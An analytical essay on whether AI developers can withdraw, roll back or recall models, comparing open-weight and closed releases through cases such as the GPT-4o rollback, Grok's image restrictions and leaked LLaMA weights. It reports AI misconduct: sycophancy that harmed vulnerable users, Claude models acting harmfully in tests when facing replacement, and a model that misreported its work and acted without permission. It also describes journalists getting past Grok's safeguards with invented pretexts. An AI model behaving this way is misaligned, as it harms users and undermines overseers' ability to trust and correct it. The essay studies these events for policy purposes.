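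A developer may also fail to use its power to withdraw a model. It has to notice the problem first, and hosting a model does not prevent misuse. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* referred to a revelation the previous month that people had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Even a developer that notices might hesitate, because it would lose revenue, damage its reputation and possibly breach contracts, while a less careful competitor picked up its customers.

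Developers probably become more reluctant to withdraw a model as it becomes more successful. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few customers could have come to depend on either model so quickly. To counter this reluctance, they suggest that developers might pool the losses from a forced withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, and that regulators might penalise companies that fail to act.

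Critics of this view also distrust its supporters' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that safety scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release theirs. After Anthropic declined to sign the industry letter, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. A commercial interest does not make the argument from irreversibility wrong, but it is a good reason not to let companies that sell closed models decide which open ones are too dangerous.

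A company can share the power to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota, where any worker on a production line could pull a cord to stop it, and the pauses in Covid vaccine trials. When a volunteer fell ill, the company or an independent safety board could halt the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed its advice. A similar board for AI models would make it harder for a developer to ignore a danger, or to invent one as an excuse for dropping an unprofitable product.

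Sharing the power to withdraw a model makes mistaken withdrawals more likely if each party can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues treat the general case, in which any member of a group can block a good step, as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If ten parties could each halt a safe model, and each independently had a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance that at least one would halt it is about 40%. These mistakes would hurt customers, though the developer could restore the model afterwards. It would make sense to let many parties order a short pause but require wider agreement for a permanent withdrawal.

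Finally, the power to withdraw a model becomes less useful once other developers release open models that can do the same harm. O'Brien and colleagues worry that open models could soon match the abilities that led a company to withdraw a closed one. The withdrawal would then still inconvenience the company's customers but hardly slow an attacker, who could download a substitute.

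## The case for deciding by capability and by what is already available

Some researchers and officials reject both a general freedom to publish weights and a general duty to withhold them, because the value of withholding a model depends on what else people can download. They accept the loss of recall for a model that is weak or adds little to what attackers already have, but they would withhold one that gave many people a dangerous new ability. It is hard to draw the line between these cases, and there are at least four proposals for doing so.

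### Comparing a release with what already exists

OpenAI informally applied the idea of marginal risk to GPT-2, and in 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made it the central test for open models. Tse and colleagues describe the test as a comparison of a new open model with existing tools and closed models. If the new model only repeats what people can already get cheaply and easily, releasing it adds very little risk. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost nothing to the books and videos that already do so.

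The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a compatible conclusion in July 2024. According to Toh and Jain, it found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to respond as models became more capable.

The result of the test depends on what counts as already available. If closed models count in full, the test ignores the safeguards lost when a model's weights are published. Anthropic could publish the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and claim to have added no risk because customers can already use the model as a service, even though Anthropic's monitoring, filters and bans would no longer apply. If only open models count, the best open model always adds something, because no other open model matches it.

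Experience with image generators suggests that closed models are a poor baseline. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Operators of closed image services can refuse such requests and report or ban the people who make them, so a closed model with working safeguards is less useful to a criminal than an open one of the same quality.

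A developer may also claim that its model adds little risk without having checked. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

### Sorting models into tiers

*Beyond the Binary* puts the burden of proof on developers and would allow a release only with credible evidence that they can control the risks. The US agency's position, by contrast, left developers free to publish until evidence of added danger emerged. The paper's authors expect most models to remain open, and they don't ask anyone to withdraw existing ones. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as they can apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Others might use it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment without receiving the weights.

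The paper leaves government AI safety institutes to work out the thresholds, so it gives no firm verdict on any particular model. It also accepts that models may eventually become too capable to release openly in any safe form, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Toh and Jain propose a more definite scheme with three tiers. They would allow open weights for models meant for learning, and open or restricted weights for models meant for research and development. Nobody could publish the weights of frontier models, but vetted organisations would use these models under agreements that record who did what. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful system into the most open tier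 by calling it educational.

The autonomy rating runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Level 3, for systems that work for extended periods with authority to act, pushes a system towards the most restricted tier even if its capability alone would not. Many leading open models may already qualify for level 3, since developers increasingly build them for such work. For example, Z.AI announced GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks".

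Capability is hard to rate. Regulators often use the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. But a model trained with less computing can be more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023, and that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about a quarter as many. Kimi K2.5 nevertheless scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A rule based only on the EU's threshold would restrict GPT-4 but clear the more capable Kimi K2.5. Toh and Jain therefore let heavy computing move a model into a stricter tier, but don't treat light computing as proof that a model is harmless.

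### Staying behind the closed frontier

OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss in 2025 suggests a simpler rule, under which a developer could publish any model that is less capable than the best closed ones. OpenAI tested whether it could make gpt-oss perform malicious tasks, concluded that the model was no more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and published it.

The best argument for this rule is that a new ability first reaches the public in a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw. If the ability causes unexpected harm, open developers find out before they publish anything similar. They get some of the benefit of a staged release without having to run one.

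But a closed model might cause no disaster because its safeguards work, so its record is weak evidence that the same ability would be safe without them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call OpenAI's standard a "moving target", since it depends on which other models exist at the time, and point out that the company applied its own internal framework without outside oversight.

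### The framework of November 2026

Tse and colleagues combine parts of the other approaches. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes some of the most capable open models and so has a direct interest in the rules it helped write.

Under their framework, developers weigh a model's likely uses, its potential misusers and the harm it makes possible against society's ability to withstand that harm. Developers should judge the model by what a well-funded team could make it do with further training, not by how it behaves when published. A model's weights can therefore be too dangerous to publish even when offering the same model as a hosted service would be acceptable.

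The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights of a green model. For a yellow model, it should use a staged release, give access to vetted researchers or offer the model only as a service while it considers publication. It should suspend the release of a red model. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the most capable closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified check.

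The "red lines" that put a model in the red zone come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, and acknowledge that developers may reach different conclusions about the same model. Including society's resilience in that judgement is sensible, but the zones don't solve the problem that published weights reach every country at once. A developer that thinks of well-defended banks at home may underestimate the harm its model could do to a poorly defended hospital abroad.

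### What the rules would permit today

The rules disagree about three current models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists the leading models as of 3 December 2026, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model, Amazon's Ergo as the best American open model, and Claude Fable 5.2 as the best closed model. The table gives the most likely verdict under each rule. The last column is hypothetical because Anthropic has not published the weights of Fable 5.2.

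| Rule | Amazon Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk, counting closed models | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Marginal risk, counting only open models | Publish | Publish only if its extra abilities are harmless | Probably withhold |
| Tiers based on demonstrated safety | Publish if the developer shows it can control the risks | The same, or vetted researchers only | Vetted researchers at most |
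| Three tiers of access | Depends mainly on its autonomy | Withhold | Withhold |
| Behind the closed frontier | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| Green, yellow and red zones | Publish unless tests show serious danger | Publish unless tests show serious danger | Publish unless tests show serious danger |

The rules, none of them binding, differ most over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which raised the level of capability that anyone can download. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones yet, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

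### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days from the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. He uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because an open model's score stays the same as time passes. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December.

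The lag has no obvious downward trend on this measure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. In mid-2026 the AI company Doubleword extended a trend line through scores on a related index until the gap vanished, and used the resulting date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). Raschka measured a gap of three months on that date.

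Other general measures give similar figures. Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It put the May gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would take.

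These figures may be too low, because many of the tests are public and their questions can end up in a model's training data. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a similar difference for GLM-5.2. Z.AI had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier.

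For decisions about release, the gap in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The testers also had models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat.

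In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability to reach its figure for GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher number does not show that the gap has widened again.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended company if someone gave it initial access. The best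 closed models completed the attack six or seven times in ten.

### Whether withholding one model changes anything

The conditional view assumes that withholding a model achieves little if similar ones exist. That is plausible for Ergo, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher and had been available for almost four weeks when Amazon published Ergo. An attacker would gain from Ergo only if it were better at a particular harmful task.

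The assumption is less convincing for Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. Closed models had reached its level, but a month after its release no other open model had. If Moonshot had not released the weights, people who wanted that level of ability without a supplier's safeguards would have had to wait at least a month, and perhaps much longer. If the next open developer had trailed the closed frontier by as much as Amazon did, it would have matched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late February 2027, almost four months after Moonshot's release. Another Chinese developer might well have matched it sooner.

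Withholding therefore matters most for the leading open model, and its effect lasts until the next developer catches up. Several developers would have to withhold their models together to gain more time.

An overall score is also weak evidence that two models are equally dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and flagged that it might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Beyond the Binary* points out that DeepSeek's R1, an open model updated that May, outscored Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index the two are about level, at 142 and 143. These scores come mostly from general tests of knowledge and skill. R1 could have equalled Opus 4 on them while being much less useful to someone making a weapon, so Anthropic's caution may still have achieved something. To apply the marginal-risk test properly, an evaluator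 has to compare the two models on the dangerous task itself.

### What a few months could buy defenders

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems. These defenders can use a new model to look for weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. This could make a real difference in software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it.

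Fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, though. Open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users in an update, and attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. For six releases, the model turned published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Z.AI had published GLM-5.3 after the staged release that its framework cites as an example, so careful staging did not prevent the public from getting this ability.

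Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that six months is not long enough for defenders to finish repairing flaws. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, so many critical flaws were disclosed that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that emergency teams were strained, but thinks this looks like "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. He expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. If he is right, a delay helps defenders clear only part of the backlog.

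A delay also hurts some defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that models which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, since a technology company with skilled staff can use a new open model almost at once, while a hospital mostly needs time.

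The delay may be longer for attackers with little money, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. Attackers who can rent computing power don't have to wait for small models to catch up. At list prices, AISI put the cost of one long run in its simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

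Amodei expects defences against biological weapons to take years, so a few months would achieve much less there. The time would help mainly if governments used it for something specific and quick, such as tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### How small steps add up

When a rule compares a new model with existing ones, each open release permanently raises the baseline for the next model, because the release can't be undone. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each increase looks acceptable by itself.

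Epoch AI's scores show how this could happen. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 scored 142.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 that July, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. No model scored more than 3.6 points above the one before it, and their margins of error overlapped each time. An evaluator could truthfully have said at every release that the new model was not clearly more capable than the last. But the margins for the first and last models don't overlap, and the total rise, 9.4 points, is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores measure general capability, so they don't show that danger rose by the same amount.

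Supporters of the marginal-risk test can reply that the ratchet is a fact about the world and not a fault in the test. Once an ability is freely available, refusing to publish another model with the same ability protects nobody. This is true of a model that only equals the existing ones, but it does not justify releasing one that goes slightly further, and those releases cause the ratchet.

Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has shifted the appropriate threshold for release. The simplest way would be to compare each new model with those available on a fixed date as well as with the latest ones. In the example above, a comparison with May 2025 would have shown the change that the step-by-step comparisons missed. Developers might also find that the rise was harmless because defences had improved just as fast. If they found that it was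 harmful, they could stop the next release but not undo the earlier ones, so they would have to hold the review well before they expected trouble.

The rule of staying behind the closed frontier lets open models acquire any ability that closed models already have, so it can delay a dangerous ability but not prevent it. A review does not solve this problem. The rule would also need a fixed limit, such as the red lines in the framework by Tse and colleagues or the ban on public frontier weights that Toh and Jain propose.

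Such a limit works only if every capable developer respects it. Petropoulos and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable safety tests. If one developer exceeds the limit, the others can correctly argue under the marginal-risk test that their own models add no new risk.

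## How well withdrawal and rollback work for closed models

How much a developer loses by giving up the power to withdraw a model depends on how well that power works for closed models. OpenAI used it in April 2025 to roll back a faulty ChatGPT update, and later published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o rollback

ChatGPT's standard model at the time was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024 and updated several times since. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. OpenAI trains the model on examples of ideal replies, then has it write its own replies and scores them with several "reward signals". These measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, so the mix of signals shapes how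 the finished model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

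The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and four of them said that users were also more likely to return to this version daily.

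Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics and chose to rely on the metrics. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the company's biggest mistake.

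OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the full reversal about five days after. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to get the older version back.

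The rollback is good evidence that the developer of a closed model can correct a fault for everyone within days. It is weaker evidence that a developer could deal with more serious dangers as quickly, because this fault was unusually easy to notice. Users complained at once and posted absurd examples, such as ChatGPT's reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Someone who discovers that a model is good at planning cyberattacks has good reason to keep quiet. The developer would then have to find the problem through its own monitoring, which might take much longer.

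### The version that OpenAI restored

A rollback changes only future responses. If somebody quit a job or stopped taking a medicine that weekend because ChatGPT encouraged it, restoring the old version did not reverse the decision.

OpenAI went back to an update from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the March update was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. More than three months later, OpenAI conceded in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare.

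Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how much harm the restored version did, because the count does not separate one version from another and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will have a crisis for unrelated reasons.

According to the investigation, OpenAI was slow to see the problem because its own investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company could have searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress too. An early warning came in March, a month before the faulty update, when people emailed Altman about the incredible conversations they were having with the chatbot.

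After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations, which the developer of an open model could not have done with private copies. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people by the same calculation. These figures do not show that the model caused users' condition, but they give the company a baseline for judging whether a change to the model helps.

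### If the weights had been public

Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back, with gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have rolled back. The contrast holds whether or not gpt-oss-120b has a comparable fault. The model is downloaded 3 million times a month, but this is only a rough guide to how many people would keep a faulty version, since one person may download it many times and one copy may serve thousands of people.

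If OpenAI had published the weights of the sycophantic GPT-4o, it could have replaced the download and warned people, and many would probably have switched. But the users in the A/B test had liked the flattering version, so some people would have kept it, and companies that built apps on it might have kept it because their customers came back more often. The power to recall a model matters most for faults like this one, which the people running the model would rather keep.

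On the other hand, open distribution would have spread the fault more slowly. OpenAI moved its users to the new version within two days, and later admitted it had not proactively announced the change because it expected the effects to be subtle. People running their own copies would have switched at different times, and cautious ones could have waited to hear about other users' experiences. Central control spreads mistakes as quickly as corrections. This works well if the developer notices its mistakes within days, as OpenAI did with the April update. It worked less well for the March version, which OpenAI made the default again for everyone despite its flattery.

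### Retiring a model because it is harmful

Deprecation is slower than rollback, but it could remove a harmful model for good. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models from its API, and at least three months for specialised variants, according to its list of planned retirements, *Deprecations*. Experimental "preview" models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster if "safety or compliance concerns" require it.

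Safety is not the stated reason for any of the list's 2025 or 2026 retirements. Where OpenAI explains a retirement, it cites declining use, better reliability, newer products or making it easier for customers to choose a model. In May 2026 it gave a similar reason, "limited usage", for retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT.

Developers have openly taken down products for behaving badly, as Microsoft did with Tay, but Tay had been running for less than a day. Two Claude models went offline in June 2026 because of a government order. Among established models, GPT-4o's retirement comes closest to one made for safety reasons, although OpenAI did not announce it that way.

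OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default. GPT-5 was less likely to validate whatever users said. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But users protested so strongly that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being.

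On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had valued in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement gave no safety reason.

A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima describes a further motive. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed somebody else. Lawyers for the plaintiffs said the lawsuits had pushed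 OpenAI to act, and one of the lawyers, Jay Edelson, said it should have acted sooner.

Low demand and concern about harm could both have influenced the decision. The announcement gave no safety reason, but that is weak evidence that safety played no part, because a company defending itself against such lawsuits has an obvious reason not to call its product dangerous.

It is also hard to say how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than other models. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o was the default model in the world's most popular chatbot for much of that time, it would probably appear in most cases even if it were no worse than other models. The comparison with GPT-5 is better evidence because the reviewers examined both models.

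If OpenAI did retire GPT-4o for safety, it acted slowly, removing the model from ChatGPT more than nine months after the rollback and six months after admitting that the model had missed signs of delusion. The retirement also covered only ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed that the models would remain available through the API, where other companies could still build chatbots on them. OpenAI removed one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API four days after the ChatGPT retirement, but scheduled the original May 2024 version to stay until 23 October 2026, more than eight months later.

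Routine deprecation does not always end all use of a model, even a closed one. OpenAI tells API customers that some of them may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. This is valuable to a company that has tested its product with one version, and OpenAI could presumably refuse if the model were dangerous.

Long notice periods cause a similar conflict. Six months' notice gives a hospital time to test a replacement, but if the old model is giving patients bad advice, they get six more months of it. A developer can resolve the conflict by shortening the notice and saying openly that safety is the reason, because customers have no reason to hurry if it cites only low usage.

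Retiring a model could itself create a safety problem. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Because no real retirement was involved, the finding is a reason to plan withdrawals carefully rather than avoid them.

OpenAI has been more willing to cite safety before a release. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision is consistent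 with OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o rollback, to let problems such as deception block a launch even when other results looked good. Cancelling a launch is much easier than withdrawing a product, though, because no customer depends on the model yet.

### Switching off one function

A developer can also keep a model running and remove only the function that causes harm. Elon Musk's company xAI tried this in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot built into Musk's social network X. Users were using a new photo-editing feature to make sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported on 3 January that Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of urgent fixes.

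On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Researchers had found that the tool was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualised images an hour, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. But people could still make images without a subscription in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

X announced stricter measures on 14 January, at least eleven days after the company admitted the problem, Mahima Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Grok would no longer produce sexualised images in public posts on X, and further restrictions would apply where such content is illegal. Britain was one of the places with extra restrictions, but TechSpot, citing The Verge, reported that people there could still use free accounts to undress real women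 in images.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine Reuters journalists then tested the new limits. They gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, using invented stories in which the people pictured were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. According to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%, in mid-January. In 31 of those cases the journalists had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person.

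A second round of requests in late January produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 cases, or 67%. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed. The journalists did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their test can't show whether xAI had blocked the most extreme images. The restrictions had some effect, since Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images in the large numbers it had before.

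ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests, which suggests that xAI could have blocked most of them with more effort. Meta publishes the weights of Llama models, yet the version that the journalists used was stricter than Grok, which shows that a closed service is not always safer in practice.

Some attempts to get round the restrictions are harder to stop. In June, five months after they were introduced, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users had learned to describe a scene indirectly instead of asking outright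 for an intimate image. Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

xAI had reasons to be both stricter and more lenient. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok. But xAI had also offered a "Spicy" mode, so permissiveness was part of the product. In July it sued a US state that had passed a law against generating nude images of people without their consent. Rochefort (2026), in *xAI attaque en justice l'État qui veut empêcher Grok de dénuder des gens*, reports that the company invoked freedom of expression.

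Even if a company blocks a function completely, it cannot retrieve images that people have already saved or shared. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes lawsuits in November by people who allege that Grok created naked images from photographs taken of them as children.

### When the power to withdraw protects people

Withdrawal prevents much harm only if the developer discovers the danger early. A developer that hosts its model has access to the evidence, but somebody has to look for the right thing, and OpenAI was not looking for signs of distress in early 2025. Closer monitoring would have taken away some of users' privacy. OpenAI now searches ChatGPT conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which people who want to talk about such subjects in confidence may dislike. For rare and severe dangers, such as help with biological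 weapons, the developer may also have very few examples to learn from.

The company must also be willing to withdraw the model. This can be hard even for a company that cares about safety, because the harmful quality may be what makes the model popular. People inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users, and the tendency to affirm users that made it attractive also seems to have made it risky for some of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

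The developer also needs a safe version to return to, or must be ready to shut the service down. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o available within a day, but it had some of the same fault. A safer successor was not ready until August. Keeping older versions working would make a rollback easier, though they become less attractive as new versions add useful abilities. If every version has the same dangerous ability, only a shutdown or a working filter will help, and a shutdown becomes more disruptive as more people rely on the service.

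Finally, withdrawal or rollback works fully only if nobody outside the developer's control has a copy of the model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's weights to itself, so users could not keep running the faulty April version after the rollback.

To illustrate how these conditions combine, suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has an 80% chance of noticing a danger in time, an 80% chance of acting if it notices, and an 80% chance of having a safe alternative if it acts, and that there is a 90% chance that no outside copy exists. The chance that withdrawal works is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 46%. A power that often fails can still be worth keeping, but developers who rely on it need to do several things well. Once weights are published, the chance that no outside copy exists falls to almost zero if anyone is determined to keep one, and better monitoring or greater willingness to act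 cannot make up for that.

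## What happens when a publisher tries to take back open weights

A publisher can still stop supplying an open model, and publishers have tried this with at least four well-known models since 2023. In every case, other people kept sharing copies. The publishers differed in how quickly they acted and how hard they tried, so the cases give some idea of how far a recall can succeed.

### The known attempts

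In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of LLaMA, a language model, only with approved researchers. About a week later, someone leaked them as a torrent. Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes the file on, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the file kept spreading. By mid-March a volunteer programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, and after that it had little reason to pursue the old copies.

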